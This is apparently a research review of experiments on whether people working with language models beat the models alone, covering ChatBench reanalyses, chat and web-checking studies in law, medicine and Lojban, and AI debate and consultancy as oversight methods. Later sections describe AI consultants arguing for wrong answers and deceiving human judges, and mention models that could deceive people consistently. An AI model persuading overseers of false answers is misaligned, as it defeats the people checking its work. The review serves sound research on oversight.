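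Only 34% of ChatBench conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the person passes the question to the model, the model answers, and the person submits that answer.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Two 2026 analyses of ChatBench disagree about whether people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Riedl and Weidmann, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, report that they did. In their analysis, people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Kong and colleagues report that GPT-4o alone did better, scoring 88.4% to the pair's 85.1%.

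The two papers appear to disagree mainly because they count different things as GPT-4o's own answer. Their statistical models are also very different, but this can't explain the disagreement, because both comparisons are between simple averages.

The 71% is probably GPT-4o's score when it must reply with a single letter and no working. Riedl and Weidmann don't state this for their headline figure, but three details suggest it. When they sort questions by whether the AI can solve them, they use its score after a few worked examples, and ChatBench has such scores only for single-letter replies. Riedl and Weidmann also report a gap of 32 points between the two models, while Chang and colleagues report an average gap of 25 for free-text replies. GPT-4o's free-text scores on high-school mathematics and moral scenarios are both above 71%.

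Free-text replies are closer to what a user would get by copying the chatbot. Chang and colleagues also found that the model's accuracy in free text was a better guide to the pair's accuracy. The two differed by an average of 10 points across subjects and models, compared with 21 when the model answered with a single letter. Riedl and Weidmann's result is therefore evidence that people can beat GPT-4o when it has to answer without working through the question, but it provides little evidence about whether they should copy its replies.

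Kong and colleagues compare the answers people submitted with the answers the model recommended in the conversation, which people would have submitted had they always copied the model. The accuracy of the recommended answers isn't model-alone accuracy in the usual sense, because people wrote the prompts, but the comparison measures deference more directly.

GPT-4o's recommendation was wrong in about 135 of 1,160 conversations, and people still ended up right in 51 of them (38%). It was right in about 1,025, and people ended up wrong in 89 of those (8.7%). To make up for those 89 losses and be more accurate than GPT-4o alone, people would have needed to correct more than 89 of its 135 errors, or about two-thirds. With Llama, people corrected 74 errors and ended up wrong in 66 conversations where the model was right, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

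People responded similarly to Llama and GPT-4o. They gave a wrong answer in about 8% of the cases where Llama was right and corrected about a third of its errors, and the rates for GPT-4o were close to these. Kong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the models in how people responded. Participants didn't know which model they had, and they apparently did not figure this out well enough to defer more to the better one.

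The choice of conversations also affects the result. Kong and colleagues used only people who had recorded their own answer first, and kept the 2,199 of 2,884 cases in which the chatbot recommended a definite option. Dropping the other cases removes many of the failures that Chang and colleagues traced to incomplete prompts. Putting them back could favour either GPT-4o or the pair. If a missing recommendation counts as a wrong answer, GPT-4o's score falls. If its free-text reply to the full question is used instead, its lead over the pair may well grow, because GPT-4o could often produce answers that people failed to get from it.

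Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "synergy". Riedl and Weidmann report synergy of 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, but both figures measure improvement over the person alone, which is usually called augmentation. They include cases in which the person copied a correct answer from the model.

### Gains on questions the AI "could not solve"

Riedl and Weidmann argue that copying can't explain all of the improvement, because people also did better on questions the AI could not solve. They estimate the gain from using the AI at 0.80 in log-odds on these questions and 1.40 on the rest, which would raise a person's chance of being right from 50% to 69% and 80%, respectively.

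A question counts as unsolvable here if the model answered it correctly no more than half the time when it had to reply with a single letter. On high-school mathematics, that format lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 36 points. Many of the questions counted as unsolvable must therefore have been ones GPT-4o would solve if someone simply pasted them in. A person who did this and copied the reply would show a gain over the model alone without adding anything.

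The same problem affects one of their tests of judgment. When a person's first answer and the model's answer disagreed, people kept their own right answers and adopted the model's right answers more often than if their choices had been unrelated to which answer was correct. But Riedl and Weidmann infer the model's answer from its single-letter score, so the chatbot may have confirmed the person's right answer, in which case keeping it took no discernment. They also point to an earlier experiment with one-way advice, in which people gained nothing on questions the AI got wrong, but in that experiment people saw the same answers that were counted as wrong.

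They have a better test, which uses free-text accuracy. On questions that both the person and the model would probably get wrong alone, pairs were 4.6 points more accurate than someone who always followed the better of the two, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 8.1 points. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that a conversation can draw out an answer the model rarely gives on its own. The result doesn't show that pairs are more accurate overall, because the test leaves out the questions the model usually gets right, where people have the most accuracy to lose.

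### How much weight people gave the model

Kong and colleagues fitted their signal model to the same conversations and estimated that people gave the AI's evidence 0.285 times its ideal weight. This estimate seems hard to reconcile with the counts above, in which people ended up right on more than 90% of the questions where GPT-4o recommended the right answer.

How the researchers measured the AI's evidence explains much of the low weight people appeared to give it. They used the model's accuracy over about 50 attempts at each question, which users never saw. If the model was right every time, they treated its evidence as odds of about 200 to 1. At the estimated weight of 0.285, those odds fall to about 4.5 to 1. Users who did not know the model's record could hardly have treated such an answer as nearly certain. The low weight may therefore reflect ignorance of the model's reliability on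 a particular question as much as general distrust.

The exact figure also depends on the maximum odds that Kong and colleagues allowed. They had to set a maximum because a perfect record implies infinite odds, and different choices gave weights between 0.22 and 0.37. All are far below 1, so the finding that people underweighted the available evidence holds, but "about a quarter" is only approximate.

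When people's first answers differed from GPT-4o's recommendation, they followed the recommendation 70% of the time. In the study's simulation, a rule based on people's stated confidence and GPT-4o's average accuracy on the question would have followed it 92% of the time and raised the pair's accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. That is still slightly below the 88.4% they would have scored by always following GPT-4o. In this sample, people's confidence was too weak a guide to when GPT-4o was wrong for overriding it to improve accuracy.

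### Working with a model as a separate skill

Averages can hide differences between people, and Riedl and Weidmann's main contribution is a way to measure them. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. Each person has a solo ability, θ, and a collaborative ability, κ, which describes their performance with the AI. Each question has a difficulty, *d*, which changes by an amount *g* when the AI is available. The log-odds of a right answer are then

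working alone: θ − *d*

working with the AI: κ − (*d* + *g*)

Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with an AI. These predicted answers left out of the fitting considerably better than a single ability did, which suggests that working with an AI takes more than ordinary problem-solving. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, so the people who did best alone were not always those who did best with the AI.

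Most people answered only three questions alone, so the estimates of their solo ability are imprecise. The method compensates by pulling each person's estimate towards the group average, and Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals. Among participants who had answered six questions alone, the correlation between solo ability and ability with the AI was 0.64. The two abilities are therefore probably less distinct than the first figure suggests, but even at 0.64, solo ability accounts for only about 41% of the variation in how well people do with the AI.

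The variance in people's ability was 59% smaller when they worked with the AI than when they worked without it, and solo ability mattered only about half as much. Weaker participants gained the most, partly because the strongest had little room to improve on multiple-choice questions.

Riedl and Weidmann then isolated the part of collaborative ability that solo ability does not predict. This skill raised accuracy most on questions the model tended to get right on its own, so they conclude that it can't consist mainly of correcting the model's errors. It seems to lie more in getting right answers out of the model and recognising them. That brings a pair closer to the model's accuracy but does not by itself make the pair more accurate than the model.

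One predictor of collaborative ability was theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what someone else knows or intends. Riedl and Weidmann had GPT-4.1 rate each person's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of it, such as supplying information the chatbot lacked, asking it to justify a claim and challenging its mistakes. People with higher ratings did better with the AI, but the ratings did not reliably predict how well they did alone. People also tended to get better replies on questions where their messages showed more of these signs than usual for them, so a fixed trait such as experience with chatbots can't be the whole explanation.

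The ratings correlated modestly with the isolated skill (rank correlation 0.22). Under looser statistical assumptions, the difference between working with the AI and working alone was no longer clearly above zero. A measure restricted to reasoning about what the AI knows or can do gave a stronger result.

Theory of mind is also hard to separate from good prompting, because the ratings come from the prompts themselves. As Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge, a well-specified prompt could produce a better reply whether or not its author had thought about what the model knew. They controlled for the length, readability and spelling of the messages, and for how far people departed from the question's original wording. Higher theory of mind ratings still predicted better replies, but people who changed the wording more got worse ones. Some of the difference between good and poor collaborators may therefore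 depend on whether they gave the model the whole question.

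## Experiments on questions people cannot answer unaided

People who answer more accurately than a model after talking with it may do so because they already know some of the answers. To see how well people judge a model without that advantage, Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Participants could only talk with the model in the first experiment, but could check its answer on the web in the second. They were not more accurate on average than the model alone in either experiment.

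### Questioning the model

The chat experiment drew on 192 questions, 48 each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. The legal and medical questions came from published materials, and the researchers reduced each to one right and one wrong option. Each Lojban question paired a grammatical sentence with a scrambled version of it. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT. It had answered exactly three-quarters of the questions in each subject correctly.

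Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, one per subject. The model had answered three of them correctly and one incorrectly. Participants first gave a probability for each option from their own knowledge, then talked with the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final probability. They could not use outside sources, and they spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. The researchers gave participants the questioning tips from the experiment by Bowman and colleagues.

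The experiment had a 2×2 design. Some participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each option, before they began to chat. Separately, the researchers told some participants about a possible cash bonus.

With the model's help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. This was still below the model's own 75%, and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = .007). People corrected 72 of the model's wrong answers but replaced about 100 of its right answers with wrong ones.

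With a baseline accuracy of 55%, people had little knowledge to add. Even when they felt they were doing more than guessing, their first answers were right only 60% of the time. Short conversations were associated with higher accuracy in the earlier MMLU transcripts but not here, which is consistent with few participants having answers of their own to rely on.

Because participants gave probabilities, the researchers could measure how far each conversation moved them towards the model's recorded answer. Participants moved towards that answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. The average shift in log-odds was 1.51 for right answers and 0.80 for wrong ones. These shifts would take someone from 50% confidence in the model's answer to 82% and 69%.

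The average shift across all questions was 1.33. Someone who knew nothing about the subject, but knew that the model was right three times in four, should move by 1.10, so these shifts do not suggest that people trusted the model too little on average. People lost accuracy in the minority of conversations that left them doubting a right answer, which can't be seen in an average.

The scoring may slightly exaggerate the shortfall. An answer counted as right only if the person gave it a probability above 50%, so a person who settled on exactly 50% got no credit. If 8% of final answers were at exactly 50%, giving half credit for them would have closed the gap with the model.

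### Reading arguments for both answers

Participants who read an argument for each option were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not. The 69% was significantly below the model's accuracy (p = .003) and the 73% was not (p = .37). However, the two groups' improvement did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = .43), so these results do not show that the arguments improved accuracy.

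The arguments made people more cautious. Those who had read them moved 1.07 towards the model's answer, while the others moved 1.60. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong (p < .001), although this result was exploratory. In a planned test, the researchers found no sign that the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference between how far people moved towards right answers and towards wrong ones was about the same with and without the arguments.

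General caution could explain both findings. People had moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so a modest drop in trust could bring many of them back across 50% on wrong answers but fewer on right ones.

This caution probably made people less accurate when the model was right. If each group had about 96 people, a simple comparison would need a difference of roughly 23 points on the questions the model got wrong to reach p < .001. Those questions made up a quarter of the total, so that difference would add nearly six points to overall accuracy. The people who read the arguments were only about four points ahead overall, which suggests that they lost a couple of points on the questions the model got right. Recchia and colleagues did not detect such a loss, but one that small would be hard to detect with this many people.

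Reading both arguments also made people's final probabilities worse. Their average Brier score, the squared distance between a probability and the truth, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others (lower is better). The researchers attribute this to the others' greater confidence in a model that was usually right.

### How people overcame wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 conversations in which people ended up right although the model's recorded answer was wrong.

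| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The model argued for the right option in the chat | 20 |
| The person found contradictions, pieced together the answer, or both | 40 |
| The person learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The person apparently gave the opposite answer to the one they intended | 4 |
| The person used an outside source | 1 |
| The person already knew the answer | 1 |

In the 20 conversations where the model argued for the right option, the person could answer correctly just by deferring to it. The model had given its recorded answers as single letters without any working, but in the chat it could reason at length.

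The same instability may well have lowered people's accuracy on other questions. If the model argued for the wrong option on a question it had originally answered correctly, a person who believed it would count as having changed a right answer to a wrong one. The gap between 71% and 75% therefore reflects changes in the model's answers as well as people's judgment.

The 40 conversations in which people found contradictions or worked out the answer are the best evidence here that questioning a model can expose its mistakes. But it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is, because the researchers analysed only successes. A model can also contradict itself after giving a right answer, and a person who then stops trusting it may switch to the wrong one. This could explain some of the roughly 100 cases in which people abandoned a right answer.

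Looking for contradictions works only on a model that contradicts itself. Recchia and colleagues say it would probably fail against a model with consistent but mistaken beliefs, or one that was good at deceiving people. It is also hard to identify the skill involved. Accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (r = 0.25) and with the ability to judge syllogisms (r = 0.15), but not with performance on a test of resisting intuitive wrong answers or on a difficult logic puzzle. Numeracy and syllogism scores did not predict the main results once the analysis controlled for other factors.

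### A bonus for strategies that an AI could copy

Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on people's accuracy or on how much they trusted the model. This is weak evidence about the effect of paying people for accuracy, because the bonus did not depend on whether they answered correctly.

To earn the £6 bonus, a participant had to question the model in a way that another AI could imitate. After the experiment, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 one of the participant's conversations, told it to copy the participant's strategy, and tested it on 72 other questions. The participant would receive the bonus if this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by at least ten percentage points, regardless of how many of their own four questions they had answered correctly.

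No participant's strategy passed this test, and participants had no way to tell whether theirs would. The strategy of the participant who had unusually long conversations came closest, falling a tenth of a point short. Recchia and colleagues think the long exchanges helped by giving the model more room to reconsider its answer, much as asking it to reason step by step does.

The researchers promised all participants, including the comparison group, a place in a pool of "super-contributors" for future studies if their strategy worked, but mentioned the £6 only to some. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a small and unlikely payment to a reward that everyone had been offered. The £6 was about a third of the £18.16 that participants received anyway.

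### Checking the model's answer on the web

People had little chance to verify what the model told them in seven minutes without outside sources. For the web-research experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already done well on a short version of the task. Each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks, with 12 on each of contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. The researchers reworded the legal and surgical questions so that a search would not turn up the originals, and experts confirmed that each still had a clear answer.

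For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question on the web, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

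In this set-up, called open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for. Participants could not talk with GPT-4, so everyone saw the same answer to a given question, and the model could not change its answer partway through.

Some participants, chosen at random, also received research guidance. For each problem, GPT-4 wrote six questions that might help someone test its answer, and marked how important each was. In one problem, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The options differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and the two suggestions marked high priority were to look up exactly what each word meant.

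Final accuracy was 74% without the guidance and 73% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .19). Both averages are within one question out of 48 of the score participants would have gotten by copying GPT-4 on every question. Participants each spent about 16 hours on research (20 minutes per question) and on average were no more accurate than if they had copied.

People's scores were also close together. Without guidance, the standard deviation was about four percentage points, or two questions. If everyone had answered each question independently with a 74% chance of being right, the standard deviation would have been about six points. The narrower spread suggests that people mostly gave the same answers, probably GPT-4's, although differences in difficulty between the questions would also narrow it.

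### Growing confidence in wrong answers

Twenty minutes of research made people more confident, on average, in GPT-4's answers than they had been just after reading them, even when the answers were wrong. Between the start and end of the experiment, people moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they were not accepting all answers equally.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Participants expected the model to be right, and may have become more confident in its conclusion when they found support for any of its claims. Participants' written explanations fit this account. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another reasoned that a mismatch between the research and the AI's answer would have been a warning sign, but found no mismatch.

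This reasoning is sound when a mistake would be easy to spot. Someone who looks up a capital city and finds nothing that contradicts the model's answer has good reason to believe it. But on a difficult point of evidence law, a layperson would probably find no clear contradiction whether the answer was right or wrong, so finding none should barely raise their confidence in it.

The way people search can also make support easier to find. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes evidence that people often choose search terms that reflect what they already believe, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and search engines then return pages that match. A model's legal answer might state a real rule but apply it wrongly, and a person who looks up the rule will confirm it without checking how the model applied it.

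The instructions may have encouraged this. In the first of two waves, the researchers told participants who ran out of ideas to spend the remaining time checking specific claims in the AI's answer. They dropped that instruction for the second wave, but confidence in wrong answers still rose after research.

Misleading sources could produce the same pattern without any bias. The questions GPT-4 gets wrong may be ones on which the most accessible web pages also support the wrong answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them, and let them use any other source. Some participants never questioned the chatbot. Visiting ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy, but consulting other AI sources did. However, the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common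 misleading answers in search results, so even an unbiased searcher could easily have found support for them.

Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which searching online, without a model's answer, made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

Misleading sources are unlikely to be the whole explanation in the web-research experiment. One person who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers got 43 of the 48 right. With only five errors, that person must have correctly answered at least seven of the 12 questions GPT-4 missed. Some of those answers could have been lucky guesses, but the web probably held enough information to correct many of the model's mistakes.

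Simple deference doesn't explain the rise in confidence either. One participant said they didn't understand a legal question well enough to decide, so they leaned towards the AI because it was usually right. That is a sensible reason to keep the model's answer, but participants knew the model was usually right before they began their research, so this knowledge alone gave them no reason to become more confident afterwards.

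*What's the Difference?* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on self-diagnosis with AI advice. People became more confident when the AI agreed with them but barely less confident when it contradicted them. The opinions in that experiment were people's own, whereas in the web-research experiment people seem to have adopted the model's opinion first and then treated it much as they would their own.

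### Guidance from the model that made the mistake

People moved just as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers with the research guidance as without it, and less far towards its right ones, although Recchia and colleagues had hoped the guidance would lead people to the model's errors. In a planned analysis of the probabilities, people with the guidance improved slightly less than those without it (p = .010). In the chat experiment, the arguments were associated with higher accuracy when the model was wrong, but the guidance had no such benefit.

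Much of the guidance was poor. Experts reviewed the 72 suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, and judged 28 of them likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. The share ranged from 10 of 18 in surgery to 4 of 18 in Lojban. GPT-4's priority labels helped only a little, since about half of the suggestions it marked as high priority were useful.

Every wrong answer came with at least one useful suggestion, but participants had to recognise it and follow it up in the time they had. Recchia and colleagues note that many suggestions would have taken a long time to research properly. Working through the suggestions may also have distracted people from thinking critically about the answer. The model that wrote the suggestions had also got the question wrong, so they could easily direct attention away from the mistaken step.

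Showing a model's uncertainty can also discourage people from checking its answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people AI answers to hard medical questions, with or without a display of the model's uncertainty. People checked the web less when the display gave a separate figure for each step of the reasoning. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

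### Paying for right answers

The second wave of the web-research experiment tested the effect of pay more directly than the £6 bonus had. The 67 people in the first wave earned $17.50 for each completed question, whatever they answered. The 39 people in the second wave earned the same amount plus $15 for each right answer.

| Accuracy | Without guidance | With guidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
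| First wave | 74% | 72% | p = .027 |
| Second wave | 74% | 75% | p = .54 |

The researchers changed several other things along with pay, so the results don't establish that pay stopped the guidance from doing harm. Second-wave participants could stop once they felt that more research would not help, and they knew they could go beyond 20 minutes, although few did. They also had to explain their reasoning, which had been optional before. The researchers did not assign people to the two waves at random. The second wave also had only 39 people, so it could easily have missed a two-point effect.

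The simplest comparison is among people without guidance, who were right 74% of the time in both waves. There is no sign that paying $15 per right answer helped them, though differences between the waves could have hidden an effect. Copying GPT-4's answers would have earned them about three-quarters of the available bonus. To earn more, they had to work out which of those answers were wrong, and the payment gave them no information about how to do that.

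### Searching without seeing the model's answer

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who researched the same questions on the web without any AI answer or guidance.

| Group | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, then web research | 106 across these two groups | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and guidance, then web research | 106 across these two groups | 73% | 6 points |
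| Web research alone | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

The ten were about as accurate on average as the people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied far more. Two of them got 90% and 88% right, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than 98% of those 106 people.

Seeing GPT-4's answer may have moved everyone's accuracy closer to the model's, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. If the ten were no different from the rest, the chance that they would include both of the top two scorers out of 116 is less than 1%. That figure overstates the evidence, because the experimenters noticed the pattern only after seeing the results. They had not assigned the ten at random, and with so few people the group's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. The experiment also didn't test how the two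 top scorers would have done if they had seen GPT-4's answers first.

If the pattern is real, people who research a question independently could add much more to a model than participants in the chat experiment could. Someone who is right 73% of the time, with errors independent of those of a 75%-accurate model, would be right when the model was wrong on about 18% of all questions. Those are chances to correct the model, but showing people its answer first makes them more likely to repeat its mistakes. People could instead finish their research before seeing the answer, though none of the groups worked in that order.

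The researchers also trained GPT-4o on 72 records of the two top scorers' research, to try to pass on their skill. They then had it write imaginary research records for 362 new questions. GPT-4o was no more accurate when it could consult these records than when it answered without them. The model may have learned what good research looks like, but imaginary searches can't supply facts the model doesn't have.

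### Newer models, more time and easier checks

Both experiments used models from 2023, two-option questions and mostly lay participants, who had either seven or about 20 minutes per question. The researchers also chose questions that kept the model's accuracy at 75%. Current models would probably do better on the same questions, leaving people fewer errors to correct, and might contradict themselves less often. Harder questions could bring the error rate back up, but people would also find the answers harder to check.

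Experts might well do better. Across all groups in the web-research experiment, 16 people had professional experience in medicine and 10 in law, and neither background had a detectable effect. However, the analysis measured the effect of medical experience across all four subjects together, so the other 36 questions would have diluted any advantage doctors had on the 12 surgery questions.

Recchia and colleagues accept that confirmation bias may be weaker where answers are easier to evaluate. The LSAT, the American law school admission test, is one such case because its logic questions contain most of what a reader needs to check the reasoning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who saw a model's explanations for LSAT questions scored 72.5%, while the model alone scored 60%.

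Even with more time and newer models, people may not beat the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience access to several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could compare the models' answers and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On many questions, they had to select every correct statement from a list, which makes guessing much less effective than it is with two options.

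Overall accuracy was about 5% for novices who had only the internet and over 17% for those who could also use the models. But on most of the tests, the models alone scored higher than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using them scored 42.2%. On a test of molecular biology, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%. On a test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%, almost the same as the 41.1% average for models alone.

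The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This may be a case of complementarity, but a few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on the exam early. The written tests also relied on only ten people.

Most of the novices tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that greater deference to the models was associated with higher scores, and they suggest that novices may have scored lower than the models partly because they relied on them too little.

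## Experiments that show people explanations or arguments for both answers

Reading a model's reasons should help people decide when to defer if its reasons for wrong answers look weaker than its reasons for right ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by showing people an AI's answer and an explanation of it, without letting them ask questions.

Bansal and colleagues looked at eight earlier experiments that had seemed to show that explanations help, and found that in every one the AI alone would have been more accurate than the pair. In one, people identified deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with explained advice, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. For their own experiments, they therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, which gave the pair a better chance of being more accurate than either.

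Two of the tasks were to decide whether 50 reviews were positive or negative, one with book reviews and the other with beer reviews. The third was to answer 20 LSAT logic questions with four options each. The AI was a classifier trained for each task, not a chatbot. About 1,600 people each worked on one task, either alone or with help from the AI. Some of those with help saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw reasons for that answer, or for the AI's top two answers. The reasons were highlighted words or phrases in the reviews and, for the LSAT questions, a sentence or two that one of the researchers had written in support of an option.

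Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the data in 2026, pooling all the kinds of help.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Pair | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Oracle selection | 96.9% | 97.8% | 85.5% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 38% | 36% | 21% |

In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the pair was more accurate than either the person or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence. This was true even when the explanations covered both answers or came from a human expert. On beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw reasons for the answer.

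On beer reviews and the LSAT, showing people reasons for the AI's answer made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which is consistent with people following the AI more often. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious and people learned to discount its advice.

Bansal and colleagues also tried giving reasons for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but were no more accurate overall. People who doubted the AI's answer couldn't always find the right one. Still, on the LSAT, 63% of people with this version said the AI's help was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence.

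### Where the gain came from

On items the AI got right, pairs were more accurate than unaided people by 6.3 percentage points on books, 11.3 on beers and 24.7 on the LSAT. On items it got wrong, pairs were less accurate by 10.9 points on books, 13.2 on beers and 14.2 on the LSAT. Riedl and Weidmann found that pairs were less accurate than unaided people on all 23 items the AI got wrong.

The pairs could still beat the AI because people knew the answers to many of the items it missed. The oracle figures imply that unaided people were right on about 81%, 86% and 59% of those items. When shown the AI's wrong advice, they were right on about 70%, 73% and 44%. On beer reviews, correcting 73% of the AI's errors added 11.7 points to its accuracy and rejecting about 8% of its right answers subtracted 6.8, leaving the pair 4.9 points ahead of the AI alone.

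People in the law and medicine experiment corrected only 38% of the model's errors and were less accurate than the model. The contrast depends more on what people knew beforehand than on the form of the advice.

The pair's lead on the LSAT may also depend on which questions the researchers picked. Riedl and Weidmann treated the items as a sample from a larger pool and estimated the pair's lead over the better of the person and the AI. It was 3.6 points on book reviews (95% interval 1.0 to 6.6), 4.8 on beer reviews (1.0 to 7.2) and 4.2 on the LSAT (−2.1 to 9.9). The LSAT interval includes zero, so the advantage may not hold for new questions. The AI missed only seven of the 20 LSAT questions, so the test gives little evidence of how well people handle its mistakes.

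People also differed widely in how readily they deferred, and on beer reviews and the LSAT they varied nearly as much in this as in judgment. Someone who defers readily will look skilled with an AI that is usually right and unskilled with one that often errs, so a person's score with one system may be a poor predictor of how they would do with another.

### Debate and consultancy

In these experiments, the explanations for the two answers did not respond to each other. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue against each other in front of a judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so the side with the right answer would usually win. Researchers have since compared several set-ups, most of which used two-option questions.

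In consultancy, researchers assign a model an answer to defend. The model argues for it and replies to a judge's questions, and after a few rounds the judge picks an answer. In open consultancy, as in the web-research experiment, the model chooses which answer to defend. In double consultancy, the judge hears from two consultants, neither of which sees the other's arguments. Recchia and colleagues used a similar setup, showing people arguments for both answers before a chat. This was associated with higher accuracy only where the model was wrong.

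In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers. Both write an opening argument, and in later rounds each can attack the other's arguments. The judge reads the exchange, sometimes asks questions, and picks an answer. In open debate, one copy defends the answer the model would pick and the other defends the alternative.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success of debate with human judges. The experiment used hard questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. Most of the human debaters belonged to New York University's debate team.

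Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after human consultancy (p = .04). Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. Their GPT-4-Turbo debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

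Judges made mistakes for different reasons in consultancies and debates. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, judges had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Better debaters might therefore raise accuracy further, but more persuasive consultants made model judges less accurate.

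The verified quotations may have mattered more than the arguments. A model that judged Khan and colleagues' debates was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, less accurate when it saw both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only the arguments. Most of the human judges also said they relied mainly on quotations.

Even so, these judges probably did worse than the model would have done alone. A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 88% for people after a debate. Pooling the answers of up to six people, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. That may be a real advantage over the model, but it requires up to six readers per question, and a five-point lead on a 47-question test is a difference of only two or three questions.

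It is also unclear how much the debaters' replies to each other contribute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with double consultancy in preliminary tests on programming problems, using models as judges. The judges were still less accurate with two consultants than with debate, and the smaller judge was less accurate with two consultants than with one. But Recchia and colleagues note that double consultancy was the strongest alternative to debate that Arnesen and colleagues tested in 2024.

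### Debates about claims people already have views on

Judges of the QuALITY debates had no opinion about the story beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already had opinions, recruiting 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The participants judged factual claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which could cite sources.

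Debate raised participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Consultancy did the most harm to people who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of them kept their right answer. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

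Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue. The claims concerned ten little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

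The rise after debate is statistically significant (p = .028), but the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of the rise could come from people abandoning a false belief and guessing. Judging from the percentages, the group had only about 92 people, so its final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, or than the 48.8% after consultancy.

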